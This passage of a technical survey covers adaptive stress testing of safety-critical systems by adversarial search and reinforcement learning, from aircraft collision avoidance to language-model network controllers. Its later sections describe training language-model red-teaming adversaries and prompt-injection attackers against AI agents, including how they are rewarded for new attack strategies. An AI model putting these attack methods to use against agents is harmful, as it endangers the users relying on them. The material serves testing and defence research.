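where Q is the average return of past runs through that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there, and c sets how much the search explores. When the run reaches a point that isn't in the tree, the search adds it and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the route.

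The validation team set c to 100. Suppose that after 100 visits to a point, one seed has been tried 40 times with an average return of −60, and another 4 times with an average of −120. Their values are −60 + 34 = −26 and −120 + 107 = −13, so the search picks the seed with the lower average because it has been tried less often. The number of possible seeds is enormous, so the search also limits how fast it adds new ones. With the team's settings, a point visited N times is limited to about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, which is 25 after 100 visits.

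Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Seed 18 may produce calm air where seed 17 produced a gust, so the averages cannot predict the result of an untried seed.

### Deep reinforcement learning and what it must observe

A neural network can make such predictions because similar states have similar descriptions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, as it was for Kuutti and colleagues' front car. What the adversary learns when a pedestrian is 5 metres from the car therefore helps it when the pedestrian is 4.8 metres away. For this to work, the simulator has to provide a usable description of the state and let the adversary set the disturbances directly.

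Sometimes the adversary can observe only part of the system's state. A ship simulator, for instance, may join programs from several companies, each of which exposes only its inputs and outputs. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) give the adversary a recurrent policy, a network that carries a memory of earlier observations and actions from one step to the next. The memory helps because it takes a series of positions to show that a ship is turning. Their adversary steers several ships at once and tries to cause a collision with another ship, whose collision-avoidance system is under test.

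| Solver | What it must observe | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search on seeds | Probability of each disturbance, failure or not, miss distance, end of run | The random seed at each step |
| Deep reinforcement learning | The same, plus the state | The disturbances |
| Deep reinforcement learning with memory | The same, plus part of the state | The disturbances |

All three need the probability of each disturbance, which comes from the simulator, not the system. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, points out that the system can therefore remain a black box, but the simulator must expose these probabilities.

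### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The validation team counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They drew starting positions from a statistical model built on radar records of US airspace, favouring those likely to lead to a near collision. The adversary chose how the pilots changed speed, turned and climbed. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the adversary controlled only speed and turning, and the simulated pilot obeyed after five seconds, or three for later instructions. The simulated sensors had no noise.

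The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs of up to 50 one-second steps for each, and found near collisions in 18. With 1,000 runs per encounter, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The team chose dangerous starting positions and then searched for the worst that could follow, so these figures are not accident rates. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

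The team compared tree search with a baseline that drew random pilot behaviour from the same model, and gave both methods equal computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random testing found none at any time limit.

In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three the same vertical speed to follow, because the aircraft coordinate in pairs and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find faults that engineers consider real.

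Other failures required one pilot to dive or climb abruptly toward another aircraft just before passing it. ACAS X could prevent some of these by warning earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings in ordinary flight. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often pilots actually make such maneuvers.

### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares tree search with deep reinforcement learning on a crossing like the one described earlier. The car's driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The tree search controlled random seeds and had no access to the state, while the neural network received each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car.

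The table gives the simulator steps used and the return of the collision found, where a return closer to zero means less unusual disturbances.

| Scenario | Tree search, steps per run of the search | Deep learning, steps | Tree search, return | Deep learning, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4,910,000 | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
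| Two pedestrians | 16,100,000 | 1,000,000 | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% as many steps as tree search to find a collision, but they first multiply the tree-search counts by 100 to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. Even with this multiplication, the ratio is 43% in the second of the three scenarios, where the pedestrian starts 4 metres away. Without it, deep learning needs 16% as many steps as tree search in the first scenario, 43 times as many in the second, and 6% as many in the third. Training a network wastes simulator time when ordinary walking already leads to a collision.

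Deep learning gets better returns than tree search in all three scenarios. One reason is that each seed in tree search sets every disturbance at once, so the search cannot keep a useful change in the pedestrian's speed while removing the sensor noise that came with it. Small errors then add up over the run.

The reward that Koren and colleagues use can score a less likely run higher, though, because it replaces the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its average. They assume disturbances follow a bell curve, so the log-probability falls by M²/2. Under that curve, four disturbances of 1 standard deviation each are about 400 times as probable as one of 4 standard deviations followed by three of zero. Yet their reward gives −2.8 to the four small disturbances and −1.6 to the single large one. They also trained the network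 with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a disturbance at step 100 count about 37% as much as one at the start. The collisions they found are real collisions in the simulator, but they may not be the most likely ones.

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collision in two of the three scenarios. The third, in which the pedestrian started 4 metres away, exposed a fault in the car, which should have been monitoring the kerb.

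### Flight plans with a single score at the end

Some systems respond only after receiving their whole input. Moss tested part of an aircraft's flight management system that computes a path from a complete flight plan. The tree search still built each plan one waypoint at a time, but ran the system only once all 12 waypoints and their winds were set. A run counted as a failure if the length of a turn in the computed path differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

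Each method had 5,000 runs. One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst-scoring tests so far.

| Method | Failures | Run of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random flight plans | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

The 4,394 failures reflect fewer distinct faults, because many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and the tree search kept producing close variants once it had found such a failure. The first failure came at run 61 instead of 128, which is a much smaller advantage and could be luck. The database result is useful on its own because developers had been relying on those routes to find failures.

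Moss changed the reward so that worse failures would score higher. The reward is log p − d for a safe run and 100 times that amount for a failing run, where d is negative for a failure. This works when the failure is severe enough to make log p − d positive. But if log p is −300, a slight failure with d = −10 scores 100 × (−300 + 10) = −29,000, while a near miss with d = 10 scores −310, so the reward steers the search away from slight failures. Calculating the reward by hand for a few invented runs, including one that barely fails, takes minutes and would catch this problem before the search begins.

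### Comparing two versions of a system

A developer who replaces one version of a system with another wants to know what the new version has made worse. The ACAS X team extended their method to this question by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The adversary receives $+R_E$ if the system under test fails and $-R_E$ if the baseline fails. For runs without a failure, its reward decreases by the miss distance of the system under test and increases by that of the baseline. The log-probabilities of both runs count toward the reward as before.

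With a bonus of 100, and leaving out the log-probabilities, a run earns 130 if only the system under test fails and the baseline has a miss distance of 30 feet. If both fail, the bonuses cancel and the run earns nothing. If neither fails, and the miss distance is 50 feet for the system under test and 900 feet for the baseline, the run earns 850. The bonus has to be larger than any miss distance the baseline can reach, or the search will favor large differences between two safe flights over failures of the system under test.

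The team compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 paired runs each and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, ACAS X had a near collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, TCAS had 39 that ACAS X avoided. Runs from the same encounter tend to be similar, so the number of different encounters is more informative. The ACAS X near collisions came from 10 encounters and the TCAS ones from 22. Large random simulations are better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. In those, it had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

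A developer can learn more from the individual failures than from the totals. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before warning, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 feet per second while turning, and TCAS prevented the near collision by warning earlier. TCAS, however, sometimes reversed its instructions while the pilots were still responding to the first ones, and in one case the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before coming too close.

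Once the two systems behave differently, the same seed may produce a different turn or climb in each, because their simulators are in different states. If only one system fails, that may be partly because it happened to get harder disturbances. Where the simulator allows it, replaying the recorded disturbances in both systems would show how much the system itself contributed to the failure.

### Reusing an adversary on the next version

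Developers may change a system several times a day, and running a full search for failures after each change takes too long. Replaying recorded failures is quick, but the recorded disturbances stay the same even if the new version behaves differently, for example by braking a little earlier. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) proposes training the adversary once and running it against each changed version.

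They tested this in a simple game in which the adversary chases the system around a grid. After training on a 4 × 4 grid, the adversary caught the system from 163 of 240 starting positions, while a random pursuer caught it from 7. When they changed the system's speed from two squares per move to one, three or four, the trained adversary still caught it from between 163 and 174 positions. On a 5 × 5 grid it succeeded from 70% of positions. On a 10 × 10 grid it succeeded from only 9%, compared with 0.3% for the random pursuer.

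If a reused adversary finds fewer failures in the new version, that is poor evidence that the new version is safer, because the adversary may fit it less well. Any failure it does find is still a real failure. Qin and colleagues also prove that if the old version broke its requirement by some margin, and the change alters every relevant quantity by less than that margin, the new version fails too. For example, if the car came 0.5 metres closer than the safe distance under the old version, a change that shifts the gap by at most 0.3 metres cannot remove the failure.

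Sitorus and colleagues report that their ship adversary remained effective when they switched to another version of the collision-avoidance system, and that further training improved the adversary.

### Newer adversaries on highways and against patrols

Recent work does not show that reinforcement learning always beats simpler searches. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an adversary to drive in front of other cars and make them crash without crashing itself. The adversary received 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controlled the throttle and steering. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also encourages varied actions, and compared it with a simpler search, the cross-entropy method.

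| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 |
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Several lanes | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |

On a single lane, the cross-entropy method found five times as many failures as the trained adversary. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template it used for the adversary's driving suited that scenario. With several lanes, the trained adversary found about a third more failures per simulation, but its simulations took more than three times as long. Per hour of simulation, that comes to about 77 failures for the trained adversary and 193 for the cross-entropy method. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the 1,000 samples include the adversary's training. If they don't, counting the training would lower the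 trained adversary's hourly rate further.

Their reward has no term for probability. They checked realism afterwards by measuring how much the adversary's driving differed from an ordinary driver's. The trained adversary was closer to ordinary driving in both scenarios, but the differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions.

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, built an adversary that chooses only when and where to attack and doesn't otherwise disturb the system. A team of robots patrols a building, and the adversary succeeds if it can stay at one location for a set time without a robot arriving. It observes the robots' positions and how long ago they last visited each location. During the run, a small neural network learns to predict whether an attack on each location would succeed. The adversary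 gets training examples without attacking, because after waiting the length of an attack, it can see whether one begun earlier would have worked. The network is a critic in the plainest sense, and the adversary uses its prediction to make a single attack.

Ward and colleagues recorded simulated patrols with one to twelve robots on three maps, using four patrol strategies, and ran five adversaries against the recordings. Given an hour, the learned adversary succeeded in 76% of attempts and one that attacked at random succeeded in 52%. Given five minutes, they succeeded in 60% and 53%, so most of the learned adversary's advantage came from having time to learn. An adversary with perfect knowledge of the robots' future movements succeeded in 97% of the hour-long tests, a benchmark that few searches have. Compared with that, the learned adversary still missed about a fifth of the opportunities.

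The learned adversary succeeded most often, 74% of the time, against robots that chose their next location at random. These robots moved unpredictably but left parts of the building unvisited for long periods. The strategy that did best against the learned adversary, holding it to a 64% success rate, did worst against a crude adversary that attacks as soon as a robot leaves. The ranking of the patrol strategies therefore depends on which adversary is used to test them.

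Ward and colleagues also recorded three real robots in an office. For 90-second attacks within a 20-minute limit, the learned adversary succeeded in 84% of 25 recordings and the random one in 72%, a difference of three recordings. For 30-second attacks, the crude adversary succeeded every time and the learned one succeeded 92% of the time. There are too few recordings to draw firm conclusions.

### Where the disturbance probabilities come from

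"Most likely" means most likely according to the disturbance model. The ACAS X team's model, built from radar data, was about as good as such models get, but it still overestimated how often abrupt manoeuvres occur. The simulator left out the alert about nearby traffic that real pilots receive before ACAS X gives its first instruction. Moss combined the two usual sources, taking the spacing and direction of waypoints from an expert and the winds from weather records.

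Koren and colleagues chose their pedestrian model by hand, to encourage people to cross the road. They give 0.1 as the spread of the pedestrian's acceleration along one axis but do not make clear whether this is a standard deviation or a variance. If it is a standard deviation, an acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared lies 3 standard deviations from the average and is 1% as likely as no acceleration. If it is a variance, the same acceleration lies about 1 standard deviation from the average and is 64% as likely as no acceleration.

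Errors like this can change which failure the search returns. In the earlier table, run A was more likely than run B, with three disturbances of probability 0.1 each. If the true figure is 0.05, A's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000125, and B becomes more than six times as likely as A. The harness has recorded every disturbance, so a tester can recalculate the probabilities under several plausible models without running the system again. Failures that rank high under all of them are the best ones to test first in a more detailed simulator. Recalculating cannot recover failures that the search skipped because the original model made them look improbable, so a large change to the model calls for a new search.

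Assuming that disturbances are independent from one step to the next is often a bigger problem than getting any single probability wrong. Suppose a camera misreads distances with probability 0.1 at each step. If the errors are independent, ten bad readings in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, so the adversary will avoid them. But if dirt on the lens causes the errors, and each bad reading is followed by another with probability 0.9, the same ten readings have a probability of about 4%. The tester can allow for this by including the dirt in the simulator's state and making the probability of a bad reading depend on it.

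Continuous disturbances such as acceleration create another difficulty, because the model gives them a probability density rather than a probability. One of the near collisions had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is not the fraction of flights in which it would happen. Densities also depend on the units. If each disturbance has a density of 2 per metre, a three-step failure scores 8 and a two-step failure scores 4. In centimetres the density is 0.02, and the two-step failure scores 50 times higher than the three-step one. It is therefore safe to compare scores only between runs with the same number of steps.

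Even if the probabilities are exactly right, the most likely single run may not be an example of the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind of failure can happen in only one way, with probability 0.001, and another can happen in 50 ways, each with probability 0.0005. The search returns the first kind, although the second is 25 times as common.

When testers cannot justify a set of probabilities for the disturbances, they can constrain the adversary with rules instead. Qin and colleagues use rules such as a maximum speed and a ban on running red lights, and rank them so that the adversary cannot get a higher reward by breaking an important rule to satisfy a minor one. The resulting failures are allowed by the rules but not necessarily likely, and the tester can state exactly what the rules allow.

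## Training an adversary to edit a single input

Some systems take a single input and return a single answer. For example, a controller that assigns jobs to graphics processors (GPUs) receives a list of jobs and selects the ones to run. Because such a system has no sequence of steps for an adversary to disturb, reinforcement learning can treat each edit to the input as a step. The state is the current job list, the action is a change to it, and the reward is how far the system's answer to the edited list falls short of the best possible answer.

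Suppose a cluster has 40 GPUs and three jobs are waiting.

| Job | GPUs needed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 45 |
| C | 20, edited to 25 | 60 |

The controller picks the most productive job, then adds whatever still fits. Before the edit, it picks C and A, for a throughput of 110, which is the best possible. After the edit, which changes one number by five, it still picks C, but only 15 GPUs remain and neither of the other jobs fits. Its throughput is 60, while A and B together would have given 95, so the adversary's reward is 35.

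LENS, the search tool that Alizadeh and colleagues built for network controllers, works this way. Two of the controllers they tested, LMTE and LLMCoSolver, contain language models. LMTE routes traffic through a network, and LLMCoSolver chooses jobs for a GPU cluster. For LMTE, the state is a table of the traffic demand between every pair of sites, and one edit can change several demands at once.

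### How LENS learns which edits to make

LENS uses soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network to propose edits and a value network to judge them. In Kuutti and colleagues' car-following tests, the value network estimated future reward from the state alone. In soft actor-critic it estimates future reward from a state and a proposed action together, written Q(s, a). Training moves this estimate towards a target:

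$y = r + \gamma \left[ Q(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \right]$

Here r is the gap after the edit, s′ is the edited input, a′ is the policy's next edit, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability of that edit under the policy. The last term, weighted by α, is a bonus for improbable edits that keeps the search from settling on one kind of edit too early.

Suppose the edit produces a gap of 35, γ is 0.9, the value network estimates 300 for the next edit, and the bonus is 10. The target is 35 + 0.9 × (300 + 10) = 314. If the value network had estimated 280 for the current edit, training raises that estimate, and the policy becomes more likely to propose the edit on similar inputs.

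The adversary's reward at each step is the current gap, not the change in the gap. Ten steps at a gap of 40 therefore give a total reward of 400 before discounting, while one step at 60 followed by nine at 20 gives 240. A tester usually wants the input with the gap of 60. The search may well end on a milder input, so the harness should keep the worst one found at any step.

A replay buffer stores the input, edit, result and reward from every step. The learner reuses this data many times, whereas many reinforcement-learning algorithms discard theirs after each update. Reuse matters because each new reward requires calling a language model and running an optimisation program to find the best possible answer.

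### Keeping edits valid and evaluations affordable

After each edit, LENS moves the input to the nearest permitted one, a step called projection. It evaluates only the projected input and makes the next edit from there. If the limits allow only two positive demands and an edit produces demands of 8, 5, 3 and 1, projection keeps the 8 and the 5 and sets the others to zero. To keep traffic local, LENS sets demands between distant sites to zero. To add a new kind of limit, a tester only has to write a new projection.

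LENS also saves time by measuring the gap only every k steps, or sooner if the input has moved far enough since the last measurement. In between, it reuses the latest measured gap as the reward. On LMTE, measuring every second step made the search 1.5 times as fast and the largest gap 8% smaller. Measuring every fourth step made it 2.8 times as fast and the gap 13% smaller. The adversary learns less precisely because some edits are rewarded for a gap that other edits produced. But a tester measuring every fourth step could run the search almost three times in the time one full search takes, which may well more than make up for the 13% loss.

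If the same input comes up again, LENS reuses the stored gap. This is safe for a controller that always gives the same answer to the same input. If the answers vary, the cache keeps one answer, which may be unusually good or bad, for the rest of the search, so the tester should rerun the worst inputs without the cache. For an input close to an earlier one, LENS starts the optimisation program from the earlier solution. That cut a search on a hand-written routing rule from 23.6 minutes to 7.5, but saved only 3% on LMTE, where most of the time is spent waiting for the language model. LENS can also run several searches in parallel from different starting inputs and let them share the worst inputs they find.

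### Refining the input in stages

Reinforcement learning often finds the rough shape of a bad input, such as which demands should be high, but not the best values. Each edit changes many fields, so an edit that improves one field can undo an improvement in another. LENS addresses this by periodically pausing the search to freeze the fields that matter most to the current gap, then continuing with the others.

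To decide which fields to freeze, it replaces one field at a time with M other valid values and measures the gap for each. The importance score of field i is

$R(I) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} R_{i,j}$

where R(I) is the current gap and R with the subscripts i, j is the gap after the j-th replacement of field i. Suppose the current gap is 50 and M is 3.

| Field | Gaps after replacement | Average | Score | Decision |
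|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | Freeze |
| 2 | 50, 55, 48 | 51 | −1 | Leave open |

Changing field 1 removes most of the gap, so LENS keeps that field's value. Field 2's present value has little effect on the gap, and one replacement raised the gap to 55, so searching field 2 further could widen it.

Scoring every demand would take many evaluations. A network of 12 sites has 132 demands, counting each direction separately, so trying three replacements for each would take 396 evaluations per stage. Changing one field at a time can also miss fields that matter jointly. If either of two large demands is enough to overload a link, replacing only one leaves the gap at 50, so both score zero. Both then stay open to editing, and a later edit that lowers both loses the gap.

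Alizadeh and colleagues compared LENS with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same search budget. In describing the method, they say the gaps from ordinary reinforcement learning were three to five times smaller, but in their results they report that LENS's gaps were 50% to 1,000% larger (1.5 to 11 times the size). The wider range is safer to quote. Staged refinement helped in every case, but sometimes only modestly.

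### Results on the two language-model controllers

The table sets LENS's gaps beside the controllers' ordinary test results and the margins over simpler searches.

| | LMTE | LLMCoSolver |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Route traffic on a network called B4 | Choose jobs for 200 GPUs |
| Training inputs | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Ordinary test set | Over 99.5% accuracy | Largest gap of 4 throughput units |
| Largest gap found, no realism limits | 57.5% of link capacity | Not reported |
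| Largest gap found, with limits | 15.4% of link capacity | Over 100 throughput units |
| Margin over the best simple search | 180% | 130% |

The simple searches were random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing. Hill climbing keeps a change only if it widens the gap. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that narrow it, but fewer as the search goes on. None of the three learns a general rule about which edits work. On LLMCoSolver, LENS's lead grew with the number of jobs. This is consistent with such a rule mattering more when there are more fields to edit.

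LENS's margin of 180% on LMTE means that its gap was 2.8 times the largest gap the simple methods found, which must therefore have been about 5.5% of capacity. A gap of 5.5% is still a substantial finding about a controller with over 99.5% accuracy, and the simple methods take an afternoon to set up. On Teal, the routing program without a language model, LENS's margin was about 120%. On the hand-written routing rule, LENS eventually matched a white-box tool.

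Each figure is the largest gap from five runs with different random seeds, for both LENS and the competing methods. A tester who runs LENS once should expect a smaller gap, but the best-of-five figures don't show how much smaller. The paper's introduction and results section differ slightly. The introduction gives 15.5% for LMTE and a gap for LLMCoSolver 28.5 times the largest in the test set, while the results section gives 15.4% and more than 25 times. Both multiples are consistent with a gap of over 100 units, and neither difference affects the conclusions.

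The choice of denominator matters more. Every unit of traffic uses capacity on at least one link, so even a perfect program cannot route more than the total link capacity. If traffic crosses two links on average, a perfect program can route at most half of that total. A gap of 15.4% of capacity would then be at least 31% of the traffic a perfect program could route.

### Why the adversary repeats itself

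LENS looks for the worst input it can find, and its developers leave collecting many different bad inputs to future work. Anyone who wants to fix a system needs that variety, but reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. Most of the evidence for this comes from red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In this red-teaming work, the adversary is a language model that writes test prompts, and a judge decides whether the system's reply counts as a failure.

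According to *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an adversary that has found a few prompt patterns with high rewards keeps using them and stops exploring. The arithmetic of a common training method shows why. The adversary writes, for example, 16 prompts on the same topic, and each earns 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. These advantages are the same whether the 4 successful prompts repeat one idea or use four different ones.

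Small differences in success then compound. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a training run in which prompts with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time in rounds 7 to 12, while the rest succeeded 21% of the time. In a rough model where the common opening starts with a 10% share and each round changes each group's share in proportion to its success rate, the common opening would have 59% after five rounds and 95% after ten. In the actual run, its share rose from 7–16% in rounds 7 to 11 to 83–88% in rounds 21 to 24. Prompts with other openings still succeeded about half the time late in the run and might have led a developer to different faults, but the adversary had nearly abandoned them because they were slightly less reliable.

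Tava measures the loss by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and averaging the distances between prompts on the same topic. Dividing the trained adversary's average by the untrained one's gives the share of diversity retained. In one run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the adversary retained 60%. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs that had lost 37% to 39% of their diversity by the final check. Over the same period, the success rate of the first prompt tried on each topic rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of diversity.

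In those runs, the system under test was also being trained to resist the adversary, which might have narrowed the search. Tava checked this by repeating the training against a system that never changed, which is also the usual situation in testing. The search narrowed sooner, with the adversary retaining 50% of its diversity after 12 rounds, compared with 89% against the changing system. After 24 rounds, the figures were 52% and 55%. The narrowing clearly doesn't require a changing system, although there was only one run of each kind, and part of the loss came from prompts getting longer, since longer prompts tend to have closer embeddings.

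Making the adversary's choices more random does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two recent techniques for keeping the adversary's outputs varied while both models trained, and neither prevented the loss of diversity.

### Rewarding novelty

A more direct remedy is to pay the adversary for tests unlike its earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of novelty reward. In curiosity-driven red teaming, the adversary receives a reward when it completes a prompt x:

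$r_{\text{novel}} = -\sum_{x'} \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$

Here φ turns a prompt into its embedding, and the sum runs over a sample of earlier prompts x′. The product is large when two prompts are similar, so repetition lowers the reward. The other kind gives the adversary a bonus after every word or word fragment it adds. The bonus is 1 / (ρ(s) d(s)), where s is the text so far, ρ(s) is how common such text is among all earlier prompts, and d(s) is how common it is in the current adversary's output. The adversary therefore gets feedback while it is still writing the prompt, much as a continuous score helps an adversary before it reaches a failure.

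The weight on novelty has to be chosen carefully. The table uses the average similarity instead of the sum, and adds 1 to the novelty reward only when the system fails.

| Test | Average similarity to earlier tests | Total, novelty weight 0.5 | Total, novelty weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, system fails | 0.95 | 0.525 | −0.90 |
| New, system fails | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| New, system copes | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

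With a weight of 0.5, a new failure scores highest, followed by a repeated failure and then a harmless new input. Raising the weight to 2 puts a harmless new input above a repeated failure. An adversary that has trouble finding new failures may then produce gibberish, which easily differs from everything before it.

Zheng and colleagues compared five adversaries on the same code, with three seeds each. One had no novelty reward, one was rewarded for varied replies from the system, and three were rewarded for varied prompts. Two of those three also had a limit on gibberish, enforced by a penalty that grew whenever the adversary broke it. These two balanced finding failures with keeping prompts readable better than the others did, and rewarding novelty at every word worked about as well as rewarding it once per prompt. None of the five scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of toxicity and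 diversity. The researchers' own method, tested as a sixth, scored far higher, but they rewarded it for the same diversity score that the combined measure uses. The adversary and the system were both GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

Adding a novelty term can also stop the adversary from learning. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) penalised similarity to a fixed set of prompts from the untrained adversary. In one setting, this produced more varied successes than the untrained adversary had. It also produced more failures on kinds of test that were absent from training, but slightly fewer on the familiar kinds. In another setting, which had worked best without the term, adding it made training collapse, and the adversary hardly ever succeeded. The researchers gave success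 and novelty equal weight in both settings and ran each once, so a different weight might have prevented the collapse. Because the comparison set is fixed, the adversary can also move away from it once and then repeat whatever it found there.

### New wording and new strategies

Two prompts can share almost no words and still exploit the same fault. This matters in tests of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads during its work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier adversaries for this task, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their adversary could earn novelty rewards based on wording or embeddings by rephrasing or adding irrelevant text, without changing its underlying strategy.

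PISmith made one agent fail on 69% of the training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33%. He et al. then trained agents to resist the failures each adversary had found and attacked them with methods absent from both training sets. Agents trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons. This is suggestive, but each comparison used only 40 tasks. The largest difference was 19 successful attacks against 11, and the other three were one or two tasks.

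Their own adversary earns a reward for new strategies. After each success, a language model describes how the test worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduces the accumulated descriptions to a short dictionary of basic strategies, chosen so that a combination of a few entries can reproduce each description. A second language-model step then rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains a new test, and rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The reward is

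$r_{\text{coverage}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$

A successful test with a rating of 2 counts as 0.25 explained and earns 0.75, while one with a rating of 5 earns nothing, even if its wording is new. Because success multiplies the whole reward, an unsuccessful test also earns nothing, however novel it is, which removes the incentive to write gibberish. The method rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the adversary can't keep repeating its latest discovery or return to an earlier one. The adversary also receives the usual reward for success. He and colleagues put the two rewards on a common scale before adding them, because the all-or-nothing success reward could otherwise outweigh the coverage reward.

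They measured coverage by how well each adversary's dictionary explained attacks from a method that none of the three had seen. On the two agents, their own adversary reached about 0.60 and 0.77, while RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35. PISmith stopped improving after the first two dictionaries. The same kind of language-model rating served as both the reward and the coverage measure, so a person should check a sample of the supposedly distinct strategies before anyone relies on these numbers.

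### Seeding an evolutionary search

A learned adversary can do just part of the search. An evolutionary search has a large population, which helps with variety, but it usually starts from random tests and can use much of its budget on tests that are unlikely to cause a failure. In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) use a trained policy to generate part of the first population. They tested their tool, RIGAA, on a lane-keeping car and a four-legged robot in a maze.

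RIGAA's policy builds a road one segment at a time, choosing whether each segment is straight or turns, how long it is and how sharply it turns. The simulated car drives only once the road is complete. Training for roads took 2.5 million steps, which would have taken more than two years at 30 seconds per simulation, so RIGAA replaces the simulator with a simple formula for a car's motion. The main reward is the furthest distance the simplified car strays from the road. For a robot's maze, the main reward is the length of the path to the goal.

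For each new segment of a valid road, the policy receives the sum of four terms:

- the deviation on the road so far
- the change in deviation since the previous segment
- a bonus equal to the deviation, if the deviation exceeds 5
- 1 point for a segment length or turning angle it has not used before

If a new segment raises the deviation from 4 to 6 and uses a new angle, the policy receives a reward of 6 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 15. An invalid road, such as one that crosses itself, gives a reward of −50 and ends the attempt.

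Novelty contributes just 1 of the 15 points, so the policy needed another source of variety. Without a bonus for random choices, it kept producing a particular sequence of segments, but too large a bonus made training unstable and sometimes produced a policy no better than random. The developers settled on a weight of 0.005 for the bonus.

In the full simulator, roads from the trained policy put an average of 66% of the car's area outside its lane at the worst moment, compared with 35% for random roads. They were somewhat less varied, with an average difference between roads of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.96 for random roads. The robot's mazes improved less, by 34.5% in the simulator, although their score on the quick-to-compute reward had risen by 52%. A longer path evidently makes a maze harder, but path length only roughly predicts where the robot will get stuck.

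RIGAA therefore mixes the two sources. Each of the 150 tests in the first population has a 40% chance of coming from the policy and is otherwise random. The evolutionary search then runs the real simulator and favors tests on which the system does badly and which differ from the five worst found so far. It also deletes near-duplicates in every generation. In the car tests, RIGAA found 23.6% more failures than AmbieGen, the same team's earlier evolutionary search, which starts from random roads, and 83.2% more than Frenetic, a rival tool. The comparison with AmbieGen better shows what the learned start adds, because Frenetic also differs in how it searches.

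## Training a critic to predict where the system fails

A critic can save runs even without a model that learns to build harder tests. Uesato and colleagues draw thousands of conditions at random and run the one that the critic rates worst. This works because predicting a result takes much less time than running the test. Xu and colleagues need about 30 seconds to score 3,000 conditions with ten critics, while running all 3,000 at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

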